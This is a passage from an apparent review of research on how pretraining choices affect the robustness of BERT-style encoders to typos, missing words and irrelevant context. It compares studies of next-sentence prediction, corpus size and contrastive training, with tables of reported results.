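| Two segments, each of one or more sentences | Yes | 90.4 | 78.7 | 84.0 | 92.9 | 64.2 |
| Two single sentences | Yes | 88.7 | 76.2 | 82.9 | 92.1 | 63.0 |
| Full sentences in sequence, crossing into the next document if needed | No | 90.4 | 79.1 | 84.7 | 92.5 | 64.8 |
| Full sentences in sequence from one document | No | 90.6 | 79.7 | 84.7 | 92.7 | 65.6 |

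RoBERTa uses the third format. The fourth did slightly better, but it produces inputs of uneven length near the ends of documents, which forces the batch size to vary.

The first and last rows differ in both the next-sentence task and the packing of the text, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the task. The task needs two segments, and half the time they come from different documents. An input of 512 tokens may then contain two unrelated stretches of about 256. Without the task, the whole input can be one connected stretch. The table doesn't include a model trained on two segments without the task, which would separate these changes. Liu and colleagues suspect that Devlin and colleagues may have tested this format by switching off the loss but keeping the paired segments. If so, their model had the disadvantage of split text without the task's training signal.

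Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz (2020), in *On Losses for Modern Language Models*, compared three models with the smaller BERT's architecture: one trained with masked-word prediction only, one with the next-sentence task added, and one with split inputs but no next-sentence loss. Splitting the inputs clearly lowered the average GLUE score. Adding the next-sentence loss to split inputs recovered some of the drop on inference tasks, especially early in training, but didn't help on the other tasks and may have hurt them.

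Over five training runs each, the masked-only model averaged 78.1 and the next-sentence model 77.5. The standard deviation between runs was only about 0.2, so the gap is probably real. But the models' inputs were at most 128 tokens long, and splitting such short inputs may do more harm than splitting 512-token ones.

RoBERTa's small gain from dropping the next-sentence task thus seems to come largely from training on longer connected text. That could help with noise if the surrounding sentences make a damaged word easier to guess. But most noise tests use a single question, review or pair of sentences, which provides little further context.

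Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz also point out that a model can often solve next-sentence prediction by checking whether the two segments share words. Training on this task might make BERT depend on matching words, and a typo breaks a match. But Pham and colleagues found attention heads in RoBERTa that match similar words across two texts. RoBERTa was never trained on next-sentence prediction, so fine-tuning or masked-word training must be enough to produce these heads.

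*Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?* (2023) allows a rough comparison of three models that differ in whether they had a second pretraining task and what it was. BERT had next-sentence prediction, RoBERTa had no second task, and ALBERT had to judge whether two consecutive segments were in the right order. The table gives accuracy on SST-2.

| Text | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
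|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93% | 85% | 92% |
| Neighbouring-key errors | 66% | 66% | 67% |
| Swapped letters | 71% | 72% | 72% |
| Repeated letters | 63% | 70% | 65% |

The models' noisy scores are almost identical except on repeated letters, so there is no sign here that the next-sentence task matters for typos, though the models differ in many other ways that could hide an effect. RoBERTa's smaller drop is weak evidence of robustness because its clean score is suspiciously low. Other groups get well above 90% on this dataset.

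### Irrelevant passages

Next-sentence prediction does seem to help with one kind of noise, a misleading passage added to the input. In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) had BERT-large fill in a missing word in factual statements such as "Allan Sandage works in the field of ...", without fine-tuning. They then added a passage that belonged to a different statement of the same type, so that it contained a plausible wrong answer.

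BERT was right 30.5% of the time without a passage and 30.0% with an irrelevant one in a separate segment. When the statement and the irrelevant passage shared a single segment, BERT scored 12.4 points lower than without a passage, a relative loss of about 40%.

Petroni and colleagues propose that BERT uses what it learned from next-sentence prediction to limit the influence of irrelevant passages. The results from BERT's next-sentence classifier fit this explanation. On the largest group of statements, the classifier accepted 14% of irrelevant passages as continuations, compared with 90% of passages found by a search engine and 95% of passages known to be relevant. Passages it rated as more likely to be continuations also changed the probability of the right answer more. The mechanism fails on text that sounds relevant but isn't. The classifier accepted 97% of passages written by another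 language model, and on average these lowered BERT's score slightly, to 29.0%.

RoBERTa was more vulnerable to irrelevant passages, and separating them from the statement helped it less. This is consistent with its lack of next-sentence training, but RoBERTa also lacks segment vectors, the learned vectors that mark which segment a token belongs to in BERT, and it was tested on a slightly different set of statements. The contrast between the two BERT formats is stronger evidence because the model is the same in both, and it shows that BERT uses the boundary between segments. The link to the next-sentence task itself is inferred from the classifier's behaviour, though the inference is fairly convincing.

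This matters for systems that add retrieved documents to a question, where irrelevant text is common. It gives no reason to expect an effect on how models handle typos or missing words, because those errors occur inside a passage and next-sentence prediction concerns only whether two passages belong together.

### The first-token vector before fine-tuning

The August 2026 study by Tao and colleagues offers a possible clue about typos. BERT starts every input with a special token and uses that token's final vector for next-sentence prediction. RoBERTa has a similar first token, but no pretraining task that uses it to represent the whole input. If next-sentence training makes this vector a more stable summary of the text, BERT's should change less under noise than RoBERTa's.

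Tao and colleagues took first-token vectors from models with no further training and used them to rate how similar two sentences are. They replaced a rising share $\varepsilon$ of the characters at random and fitted the curve

$$\frac{\rho(\varepsilon)}{\rho(0)} = A\,e^{-k\varepsilon} + (1-A),$$

where $\rho(\varepsilon)$ is the correlation with human ratings at that level of noise, $k$ is the decay rate, and $1-A$ is the share of the clean score that noise never removes. The last column of the table shows how much noise would halve the score if $A$ were 1.

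| Model | Next-sentence training | Decay rate $k$ | Characters replaced when half the score is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, uncased | Yes | 12.9 | 5.4% |
| BERT-large, uncased | Yes | 24.2 | 2.9% |
| RoBERTa-base | No | 28.8 | 2.4% |

The next-sentence task may not explain why RoBERTa-base's score decays more than twice as fast as BERT-base's. BERT-large was trained on the same task as BERT-base, yet its score decays almost as fast as RoBERTa-base's. The decay rates of the two BERTs differ by 11.3, while those of BERT-large and RoBERTa-base differ by 4.6. Something other than the next-sentence task must therefore be able to change the rate substantially, and it could also explain the gap between the two base models, which also differ in tokenizer, casing, training text and length of training.

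The measure is also fragile because untuned first-token vectors are usually poor at rating similarity, and when the clean correlation is low, a small change in the noisy one greatly changes the ratio. The ranking also doesn't match ordinary use, where fine-tuned RoBERTa usually scores higher than BERT on misspelled text. Later training can also change the decay rates considerably.

Repeating the measurement with the average of all the token vectors could help test whether next-sentence prediction explains BERT-base's slower decay. The task trains the first token's vector directly and the others only indirectly. If so, the gap between BERT-base and RoBERTa-base should shrink when the result no longer depends on the first token's vector alone.

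### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have changed only the masking scheme or only the next-sentence task and then tested the models on noisy text. One of the two closest papers, *An Investigation of Noise in Morphological Inflection* (2023), trained several architectures to produce word forms, such as the past tense of a verb, with and without pretraining them to fill in masked characters. The reasoning was that masking adds a denoising task. This pretraining helped the transformer in every language and dataset, but on one dataset it lowered another architecture's scores in every language except German. However, the noise was errors in the training examples, and learning from faulty examples is a different problem from reading misspelled input.

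*How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn* (2022) compared the linguistic properties that models learned from five training tasks, but didn't test the models on noisy text. Models trained on two of the tasks would be interesting to test this way, because those tasks require information about spelling more directly than ordinary masked-word prediction does. In one, the model predicts only the first character of each hidden token, and in the other it predicts the sum of the token's character codes.

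A proper test of RoBERTa's two changes would need six kinds of model. The three versions that Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz trained (connected text, split text, and split text with the next-sentence loss) would each be trained with fixed and with dynamic masking. Everything else would stay the same, including the tokenizer, the text, the number of tokens processed and the fine-tuning on clean data. The researchers would then add typos, deletions and repetitions to the test sets at several rates, and check whether any gap between two versions is larger than it was on clean text.

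The experiment would require modest computing power. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz needed 13 to 15 hours per billion tokens on four 2016-model graphics processors, and they trained each model on 10 billion tokens. Five runs of each of the six versions would take about half a year on that machine and far less on current hardware. If scores on noisy text varied between runs as little as their models' average scores on clean text did, five runs would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.4 points.

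A comparison of fixed and dynamic masking would need enough passes over the corpus for the fixed maskings to repeat. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz trained on 10 billion tokens, which was fewer than three passes over their corpus. With ten fixed maskings, none would repeat in a run that short, so the two methods would be nearly the same. Fitting BERT's 40 passes into 10 billion tokens would mean shrinking the corpus to about 250 million tokens. A longer run would be better, because such a small corpus would probably weaken all the models.

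The broader idea that masking prepares models for noise would be easier to test, because Wettig and colleagues have released their pretrained models. Researchers could take models pretrained at different masking rates, fine-tune them on clean text, and then delete words from the test sets. If masking helps models handle missing words, those trained at higher rates should lose a smaller share of their clean scores. If the share lost were the same at every rate, that would count strongly against the idea.

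### What newer encoders kept

Developers have since made most of these choices based on speed and scores on clean text. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ModernBERT, an updated encoder trained on 2 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific writing. It keeps masked-word prediction and, like RoBERTa, omits the next-sentence task, which Warner and colleagues say adds "noticeable overhead for no performance improvement". They raised the masking rate to 30%, citing Wettig and colleagues' finding that 15% is too low.

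The more recent ModernBERT packs its training sequences so tightly that less than 1% of the space is unused. It trained first on sequences of 1,024 tokens and then on sequences of up to 8,192, sixteen times RoBERTa's limit. It also has a newer byte-pair tokenizer with about 50,000 entries, whereas most recent encoders reuse BERT's tokenizer. Its rotary position encoding makes attention depend on the distance between tokens, as XLNet's encoding does. ModernBERT would therefore be useful for testing whether relative positions, without permutation training, reduce the harm from reordered words.

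Noise tests of ModernBERT are hard to find. Warner and colleagues evaluated it on standard language tasks, document search and code, without adding errors to the text. The nearest evidence comes from another updated encoder, nomic-embed-text-v1.5, which is built on a version of BERT with rotary positions. Tao and colleagues included it among the nine encoders they tested after contrastive training. Its decay rate under character noise was 8.3, towards the upper end of the range for BERT-based encoders, so the newer design gave it no visible advantage on typos. ModernBERT probably has the same weakness because of its byte-pair tokenizer.

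## The amount and kind of pretraining text

RoBERTa's pretraining used about ten times as much text as BERT's, and much of the extra text came from the web. This might explain RoBERTa's higher scores on misspelled text better than dynamic masking or the removal of the next-sentence task does. More text may give a model better knowledge of words, which should help when a writer picks an unusual one. Web text also probably contains more misspellings than books and encyclopedias, so training on it would expose a model to more of them.

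### Sources and sizes

BERT's 16GB of text comes from English Wikipedia and BooksCorpus, a collection of books. Liu and colleagues kept this text for RoBERTa and added three collections: news articles published between 2016 and 2019, web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times, and web text filtered to resemble stories. XLNet's text comes mostly from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. ELMo trained on the One Billion Word Benchmark, which *Generalized Optimal Linear Orders* (2021) describes as 30 million sentences, or roughly a billion words. *Analyzing the Generalizability of Deep Contextualized Language Representations For Text Classification* (2023) says the text came from the website of WMT11, a machine translation workshop.

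| Model | Sources | Total |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo | News | 0.8 to 1 billion words |
| BERT | Books and Wikipedia | 16GB (3.3 billion words) |
| RoBERTa | Books and Wikipedia 16GB, news 76GB, shared web pages 38GB, stories 31GB | 161GB |
| XLNet | Books and Wikipedia 13GB, news 16GB, ClueWeb web pages 19GB, Common Crawl 110GB | 158GB |

The total size of XLNet's pretraining text is uncertain. The sizes that Yang and colleagues list add up to 158GB, including 110GB from Common Crawl, but Liu and colleagues give a total of 126GB, which would leave 78GB for Common Crawl. The lower figure fits the XLNet paper's token counts better. The Common Crawl text would average 3.9 bytes per token at 78GB and 5.5 at 110GB, and the other sources average 3.4 to 4.4.

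Text from the web can be fairly clean. Nearly half of RoBERTa's text is journalism, which editors have usually checked, and the upvote rule probably removes some of the worst pages. For XLNet, Yang and colleagues "aggressively" filtered out short and low-quality pages. ELMo's news text is probably fairly clean too.

### What the extra text added on clean tests

Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa in stages, which shows how much each change contributed. All the models in the table have 24 layers.

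| Model | Text | Steps | SQuAD 2.0, F1 | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 13GB | 1 million, small batches | 81.8 | 86.6 | 93.7 |
| RoBERTa, BERT's text | 16GB | 100,000 | 87.3 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| RoBERTa, all text | 160GB | 100,000 | 87.7 | 89.3 | 95.6 |
| RoBERTa, longer training | 160GB | 300,000 | 88.7 | 90.0 | 96.1 |
| RoBERTa, final | 160GB | 500,000 | 89.4 | 90.2 | 96.4 |

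The 13GB and 16GB datasets are the same books and Wikipedia text, cleaned differently. With the number of training steps fixed, ten times as much text added only 0.3 or 0.4 points, or 5% to 11% of RoBERTa's total gain over BERT on these tasks. The new recipe accounts for 59% to 72% of the gain, and longer training accounts for the rest.

The extra text may matter more than this suggests. The 100,000-step run already made somewhere near a hundred passes over BERT's 16GB, so 500,000 steps would have meant several hundred, and a model presumably learns less from each repetition. Liu and colleagues didn't train for 500,000 steps on the smaller corpus, so part of the gain from longer training may come from the added text. They also point out that they increased the size and the diversity of the text together.

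The effect of more text is harder to isolate in XLNet's results. Its MNLI score rose from 88.4 with books and Wikipedia to 89.8 with all its text, and its SQuAD 2.0 score rose from 87.8 to 88.8, but the second model also trained on several times as many sequences. When both models train on the same text, XLNet's lead over BERT depends on which version of BERT is used. When Yang and colleagues compared XLNet with the best of three BERT variants, including one without next-sentence prediction, its lead on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 6.0 points to 2.3.

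None of these experiments measures performance on noisy text. Extra pretraining text could make a model much better at handling misspelled text even if it barely improves results on clean text.

### Knowledge of words and the synonym test

Moradi and Samwald credit larger pretraining corpora for RoBERTa and XLNet handling synonyms in noisy text better than BERT. The table gives the scores before and after synonym replacement.

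| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 90.4 → 65.7 | 93.1 → 73.2 | 92.0 → 72.7 | 84.8 → 75.1 |
| SST | 92.2 → 67.5 | 94.0 → 74.2 | 93.1 → 74.1 | 87.6 → 73.1 |
| WikiQA | 91.6 → 71.5 | 94.9 → 78.1 | 93.4 → 77.3 | 85.5 → 75.0 |
| CoNLL-2003 | 92.6 → 74.1 | 93.3 → 74.5 | 92.7 → 73.9 | 90.2 → 69.3 |
| STS | 82.5 → 69.4 | 83.9 → 70.0 | 83.3 → 69.8 | 80.7 → 67.4 |

On the first three tasks, RoBERTa and XLNet beat BERT by 0.9 to 3.3 points on clean text and by 5.8 to 7.5 points on altered text. RoBERTa's lead on altered text averages 6.9 points. With only 200 texts per task, the 95% margin of error for that average is roughly 5 points, so BERT's weakness is probably real.

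ELMo's results are hard to explain by corpus size. It trained on less than a third as many words as BERT, yet it beats BERT on the same three tasks by an average of 6.2 points and has the highest score of all four models on TREC. Its drops may be small partly because its scores on clean text are low, but that doesn't explain why it beats BERT. Evidently, something other than the amount of text can produce a lead about as large as RoBERTa's.

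The results on the two remaining tasks also fit this explanation poorly. Knowing that two words are synonyms should matter most on STS, the sentence similarity task. But RoBERTa's lead over BERT on STS shrinks from 1.4 points on clean text to 0.6 when words are replaced with synonyms, and XLNet's lead shrinks from 0.8 to 0.4.

The test may not measure knowledge of synonyms very well. One altered question asks which "valued rock", instead of which precious stone, is a form of pure carbon. In another, the program replaced "diameter" with "diam" and "golf" with "golf_game", and RoBERTa no longer recognised that the question asked for a distance. Replacements like these test how a model copes with odd wording, and sometimes how its tokenizer splits a rare string. The annotators removed texts that made no sense, but strange texts that still made sense could remain.

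### Text from a different source

A broader corpus might also help a model handle text unlike its fine-tuning data. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned models on one kind of text and tested them on another, without adding any errors. The table shows how much the score changed from a test on the original kind of text.

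| Fine-tuned on → tested on | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short expert film reviews → long lay reviews | −4.4 | −5.3 | −2.8 |
| Long lay reviews → short expert reviews | −4.3 | −4.3 | −3.4 |
| Similarity of headlines → of news paraphrases | −17.1 | −24.7 | −15.8 |
| Similarity of news paraphrases → of headlines | −5.8 | −9.9 | −2.9 |
| Questions on CNN articles → on Daily Mail articles | −6.6 | −7.4 | +0.7 |

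RoBERTa loses the least in every row. BERT-large never does better than BERT-base here, so a larger network doesn't explain RoBERTa's advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the advantage comes from larger and more diverse pretraining text, but RoBERTa was also trained with a different recipe and for much longer, and their experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

A large amount of pretraining text may not be enough to make a system robust. GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, was trained on about 840 billion tokens, compared with BERT's 3 billion, yet systems built on GloVe usually lost more performance when the text changed.

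RoBERTa's advantage isn't universal either. When the models were trained on reviews of one type of restaurant (American, Chinese, Italian or Japanese) and tested on another, RoBERTa did worse than BERT-large in six of the twelve combinations, better in five and the same in one, though most of these differences were small. RoBERTa's confidence was also a less reliable guide to whether a text was unfamiliar. With a confidence threshold that caught 95% of unfamiliar texts, RoBERTa wrongly flagged 43% of ordinary film reviews, compared with 31% for BERT-large.

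Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, tested how well models cope with wrong training labels. They took two sets of film reviews and flipped between 30% and 90% of the training labels from positive to negative or the reverse, leaving the reviews unchanged. BERT-base was more robust than RoBERTa-large by their measure, and they concluded that more text and more diverse text don't necessarily help with wrong labels. This seems to contradict Hendrycks and colleagues, who studied a different problem.

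The ranking looks fragile. In one of their tables, flipping 30% of the labels lowers RoBERTa's accuracy from 94.3% to 69.8%, while BERT-base falls only from 91.4% to 80.4%. In another, which reports the highest accuracies, RoBERTa falls from 94.9% to 88.7% and loses less than BERT-base. Their results give reason to doubt that RoBERTa's larger corpus protects it against every kind of noise, but they don't show how it handles typos.

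### Practice with misspellings

Aspillaga and colleagues suggested that their models' pretraining text already contained common misspellings. That is plausible, but Liu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues report the sources and sizes of their corpora, not how many words are misspelled. In their survey, Sperduti and Moreo say only that web text contained few misspellings until user-written content spread around 2010.

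A larger corpus would contain more misspellings even if its text were no messier. If one word in a thousand were misspelled, BERT's 3.3 billion words would contain 3.3 million misspellings, and RoBERTa's corpus would contain about ten times as many. A common misspelling such as "florescent" might then appear often enough for a model to learn it, though most random typos would still be too rare.

If seeing misspellings during pretraining explains the results, RoBERTa and XLNet should have a bigger advantage over BERT on common misspellings than on random typos. Moradi and Samwald tested both kinds of error. The table gives each model's average lead over BERT across the five tasks. The last column averages the results for inserted, deleted, replaced, swapped and repeated letters.

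| Model | Clean text | Common misspellings | Random letter errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| XLNet | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| ELMo | −4.1 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

RoBERTa and XLNet have larger leads over BERT on common misspellings, by about a point, but so does ELMo, which was trained on a small corpus of news. The pattern therefore looks more like a slight weakness of BERT than a benefit of web text, and a one-point difference could also be chance. Common misspellings were also the most damaging of the seven kinds of character noise for every model on every task, which would be unexpected if pretraining had taught the models to handle them. However, other groups found real misspellings less harmful than generated ones, so this isn't settled.

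*Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi, 2025) tests two models that roughly parallel BERT and RoBERTa. One is multilingual BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia, and the other is XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa trained on 2.5TB of filtered Common Crawl text. The test sentences, in six languages, contain misspellings collected from Wikipedia's edit history by looking for words that differed by one character between two versions of an article.

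On English sentence pairs, multilingual BERT fell from 82.6% to 71.9% and XLM-R from 84.8% to 75.2%. The difference between their losses, 10.6 and 9.6 points, is well within sampling error. Averaged over three tasks and all the languages, XLM-R lost 3.3 points and multilingual BERT 3.6. XLM-R lost less in English, German, Spanish and French but more in Hindi and Turkish. The two models also differ in tokenizer and size, so pretraining on web text may not explain even this small advantage.

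The most robust models in that study were from Google's multilingual mT5 family, and Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues think mT5's very large training corpus is the main reason. But the comparison favors mT5. In name finding, the largest mT5 lost 1.9 points and multilingual BERT lost 3.9, but their clean scores were 45.2 and 90.2, so each lost 4.3% of its clean score. On sentence pairs, the largest mT5 did lose a smaller share than multilingual BERT, but it has about 70 times as many parameters. An mT5 with 580 million parameters lost 5.9 points there, only slightly less than XLM-R's 6.1.

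A better-controlled test would train the same model on clean text and on misspelled text. Sperduti and Moreo did something similar by training small BERTs on words whose letters were sorted alphabetically. Longer training helped the model trained on words with only the interior letters sorted, but the one trained on fully sorted words stayed at 0.694, which suggests that full sorting removes information that more training can't recover.

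Sperduti and Moreo also built a new tokenizer for each version of the text. The tokenizer for interior sorting had whole tokens for "shloud" and "liltte", the sorted forms of "should" and "little". Misspelled pretraining text can therefore help in two ways, by giving frequent errors their own tokens and by teaching the network what those tokens mean. But each word had only one misspelling in this experiment, and they did not test the models on ordinary typos.

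*Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) comes closer in design. It trains small language models on a fairly clean web corpus with controlled amounts of damage, and uses another model to divide a second web corpus into clean and noisy parts. However, it mainly measures how well the models predict clean text, so "robustness" in the title means that bad training text does little harm, not that the finished model can handle typos. The finer-grained damage affects tokens and spans of tokens instead of letters, so it doesn't imitate misspellings. The noisy part of the second corpus is more relevant because it probably contains real misspellings.

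Testing those models on misspelled text would be an easy next step. For RoBERTa, the best pair would be the two 100,000-step models that Liu and colleagues trained on 16GB and 160GB, which differ only in their text. If typos in the test data made the 160GB model lose a smaller share of its clean-text score, the extra text would be the cause. Comparing common misspellings with random typos would help show whether the benefit came from particular errors appearing in the pretraining text or from the model learning words better in general.

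## What later training changes

Users almost always train BERT, RoBERTa or XLNet further before relying on it. If that training makes the models respond to noise more similarly, differences in pretraining matter less in practice than tests of the released models suggest. One short round of training nearly eliminated the differences in how eight encoders responded to missing words, and removed a little more than half of the differences in how they responded to damaged spelling.

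### One recipe for eight encoders

Tao and colleagues tested the released versions of BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and five other transformers (DistilBERT, ALBERT, ELECTRA, DeBERTa and the encoder half of T5) on the STS benchmark, measuring how well each rated sentence similarity as they removed a rising share of the words. They then gave all eight models the same contrastive training and repeated the test.

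The training used 50,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, a collection of short inference examples, in which the second sentence follows from the first. For a pair with vectors $a_i$ and $b_i$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(a_i,b_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(a_i,b_j)/\tau}},$$

where $\cos$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, $j$ runs over all the pairs in the batch, and $\tau$ is a constant, here 0.05. The loss falls when a sentence's vector is closer to its partner's vector than to those of the other sentences. No words were missing from the training text.

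Tao and colleagues summarised each model's results by fitting the same curve they used for character noise, with $\varepsilon$ now the share of words removed. Retention falls at the decay rate $k$ towards a floor of $1-A$. If $A$ is 1, the floor is zero and retention is $e^{-k\varepsilon}$. In that case, a model with $k=1.5$ keeps $e^{-0.3}$, or 74%, of its clean score when 20% of the words are removed.

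In the table, "spread" is the coefficient of variation, which measures how much the models' retention differs.

| Eight encoders | As released | After contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rate $k$, missing words | 2.1 to 9.7 | 1.41 to 1.57 |
| Spread, missing words | 14.3% | 2.8% |
| Spread, replaced characters | 29.7% | 13.0% |

With 20% of the words missing, BERT kept 73% of its clean score after training, RoBERTa 75% and XLNet 77%. XLNet kept the largest share of the eight models and ELECTRA the smallest, at 72%. XLNet's small lead is consistent with its pretraining on contexts with gaps, but Tao and colleagues give one value per model, so another training run might change the order.

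The decay rates exaggerate the differences between the released models. If $A$ were 1 for all of them, models with rates of 2.1 and 9.7 would keep 66% and 14% of their clean scores with 20% of the words missing. The 14.3% spread in retention is too small for that, so some of the models must have fallen quickly to a floor and stayed there. This spread is a fairer comparison than the decay rates, and it still shrank by a factor of five.

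BERT also changed quickly, reaching the common curve within about 200 steps in a separate run with 100,000 pairs. BERT's pretraining took a million steps, so this speed suggests that contrastive training mostly reorganises what the encoder already represents.

Character noise kept the models further apart, probably because their tokenizers break up damaged words differently.

### Training objective or architecture

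Tao and colleagues conclude that the training objective, not the architecture, determines whether a model follows the common curve. Their experiment does show that masked-word prediction, permutation language modelling and relative positions have little lasting effect on how a sentence encoder handles missing words, but this result doesn't extend to ELMo because all eight models are transformers.

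Part of the original scatter in retention may come from how badly untuned encoders rate similarity. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) reports an average correlation (times 100) of 54.8 for BERT when it averages the token vectors and 29.2 when it uses the first token's vector. On the STS benchmark, *DebCSE* (2023) reports 58.6 for an untuned RoBERTa, while *SimCSE* (2021) reports up to 85.8 for RoBERTa-base after contrastive training. A loss of 10 points is about a third of a clean score of 29 but about an eighth of a clean score of 85. Training that raises every model to a similar clean score will therefore make their retention look more alike, even if noise still lowers their scores by about as many points as before.

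The experiment also did not include a second objective. All eight encoders were trained with the same loss, data and number of steps, so the effect of the loss can't be separated from that of the data or training length. Nine ready-made sentence encoders, whose developers used various data and recipes, had decay rates in the same range, so the SNLI pairs are not essential. However, E5-Mistral, a sentence encoder built on a 7-billion-parameter generative model, does not follow the common curve. Tao and colleagues count it in their text among the models that never received the sentence-level objective, but their inventory lists its training as contrastive. If the inventory is right, the objective alone is not enough to bring a model onto the curve.

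The common curve may have a simpler explanation. Removing a fifth of the words removes information that no encoder can fully recover, so models that all rate clean sentences well may lose about the same share of their scores. Training the same eight encoders directly on human similarity ratings, without a contrastive loss, would help test this explanation against Tao and colleagues' own.

Sentence training makes BERT steadier, but how much depends on the kind of training. Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *CDAE*, replaced 90% of the content words in 3,000 sentences with synonyms and used each altered sentence to search for its original. The search found the right sentence about 46% of the time with BERT's averaged vectors, 67% with the Sentence-BERT model's, and 84% with a SimCSE model's. This test is more extreme than Tao and colleagues', and it measures whether a sentence remains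 identifiable rather than how well a model rates similarity.

### Why classifiers may behave differently

Contrastive training adjusts the same similarity that the STS test measures. Fine-tuning for classification only trains a model to separate the classes, and two classifiers can do this using different features of the text. The result also depends on which class a classifier tends to predict when the text is too garbled to classify reliably.

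*On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (Neerudu, Oota and colleagues, 2023) compared a fine-tuned BERT with T5 and GPT-2, an older generative model. The table gives the share of its score on clean text that each model kept when characters were changed with a probability of 10%.

| Task | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
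| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| How similar are two sentences? (STS-B) | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Is the review favourable? (SST-2) | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Are two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

BERT's retention ranges from 14% to 88% across tasks, so no single decay rate could describe it. The three models differ little in retention on similarity and sentiment tasks. On MRPC, GPT-2 retains almost all of its accuracy, but its clean accuracy was only 72%, which puts its noisy accuracy near 70%. About two thirds of MRPC's pairs are paraphrases, so a model could score nearly that well by always answering "same meaning". BERT's noisy accuracy works out to about 36%, close to what it would get by always answering "different". The gap in retention between the two models may therefore mostly reflect which answer each one defaults to.

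Fine-tuned models can also differ in robustness when their clean scores are nearly equal. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa and the newer ModernBERT to classify text from Flipkart, an Indian online shop, with about 18 training examples per class. On clean text they scored 70.8 and 69.8. Across nine perturbed test sets, RoBERTa averaged 63.2 and ModernBERT 51.5, so RoBERTa kept 89% of its clean score and ModernBERT 74%. Fine-tuning on so few examples may have done little to reduce the differences between the two models, but ModernBERT's newer design and far larger pretraining corpus evidently did not make it more robust here.

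Some evidence suggests that the shared response to missing words extends to classifiers. Moradi and Samwald's fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet lost almost equal shares of their scores on clean text when a word was missing, though they also did so under light character noise. None of these studies measured the same encoders before and after ordinary fine-tuning, so the size of fine-tuning's effect is unknown.

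### How easily a model learns to spot noise

Zhang and colleagues looked for a property that predicts which kinds of noise will harm a model. They proposed "learnability", which measures how easily a model learns to recognise a kind of noise from a few examples. For typos in film reviews, the procedure has three steps:

1. Give every review a random label, A or B, regardless of its content.
2. Add typos to some of the training reviews labelled B, and to none of those labelled A.
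3. Train the model to predict the labels. Then take the test reviews labelled B and compare its accuracy on them with and without typos.

Because the labels are random, typos are the only useful clue. If the model hasn't learned to notice them, its accuracy is the same on both versions and learnability is 0. If it relies on them completely, it labels every misspelled review B and every clean one A, and learnability is 1. Zhang and colleagues repeated this with typos in 0.1% to 100% of the B reviews and averaged the results on a logarithmic scale so that the small percentages counted properly. Every model learned to spot every kind of noise when all the B reviews contained it, but some models needed fewer examples than others.

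Zhang and colleagues tested four models on eight kinds of noise and three datasets. They measured learnability, or how easily a model learns to spot the noise, separately from robustness, which they measured by training on clean text with the real labels. Noise that was easier to spot did more harm. The correlation between learnability and robustness was −0.64 on IMDB film reviews, −0.70 on pairs of Quora questions and −0.82 on Yelp reviews. Adding noisy examples to the training data helped most with the noise that was easiest to spot, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

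This table gives the average learnability for two kinds of noise. Lower values mean that a model needs more examples to notice the noise.

| Noise and dataset | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, IMDB | 1.79 | 1.37 | 1.59 |
| Typos, Yelp | 1.76 | 1.30 | 1.43 |
| Typos, Quora | 1.02 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Shuffled words, IMDB | 1.77 | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Shuffled words, Yelp | 1.85 | 1.54 | 1.59 |
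| Shuffled words, Quora | 1.62 | 1.23 | 1.55 |

On all three datasets, BERT learns to spot both kinds of noise most easily and RoBERTa least easily. For typos, this matches RoBERTa's usual lead over BERT on misspelled text. It fits Moradi and Samwald's word-order results less well, because XLNet's performance fell much less than RoBERTa's, and RoBERTa's should have fallen the least if learnability determined robustness.

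The fourth model, a recurrent network without pretraining, was by far the least sensitive to shuffled words, at 0.40 to 0.82. This is another reason not to attribute ELMo's losses on reordered text to its LSTMs alone.

Zhang and colleagues used random labels to measure how typos affect a model's predictions without interference from the content of the reviews. They acknowledge that they have not shown that easy detection causes poor robustness. A third factor could cause both. For example, replacing letters with digits, as in "rar3" for "rare", badly disrupts the tokens, which could make the noise easy to detect and the words hard to recognize.

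The correlations also pool all the models and kinds of noise. They could be strong because some noise is worse than other noise for every model, without explaining much about why BERT and RoBERTa differ on the same typos. The link with noisy training has a similar weakness, because when noise lowers accuracy more, there is more accuracy to regain. Zhang and colleagues argue that this isn't the whole explanation, but the correlations alone don't show that.

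### Training on noisy examples

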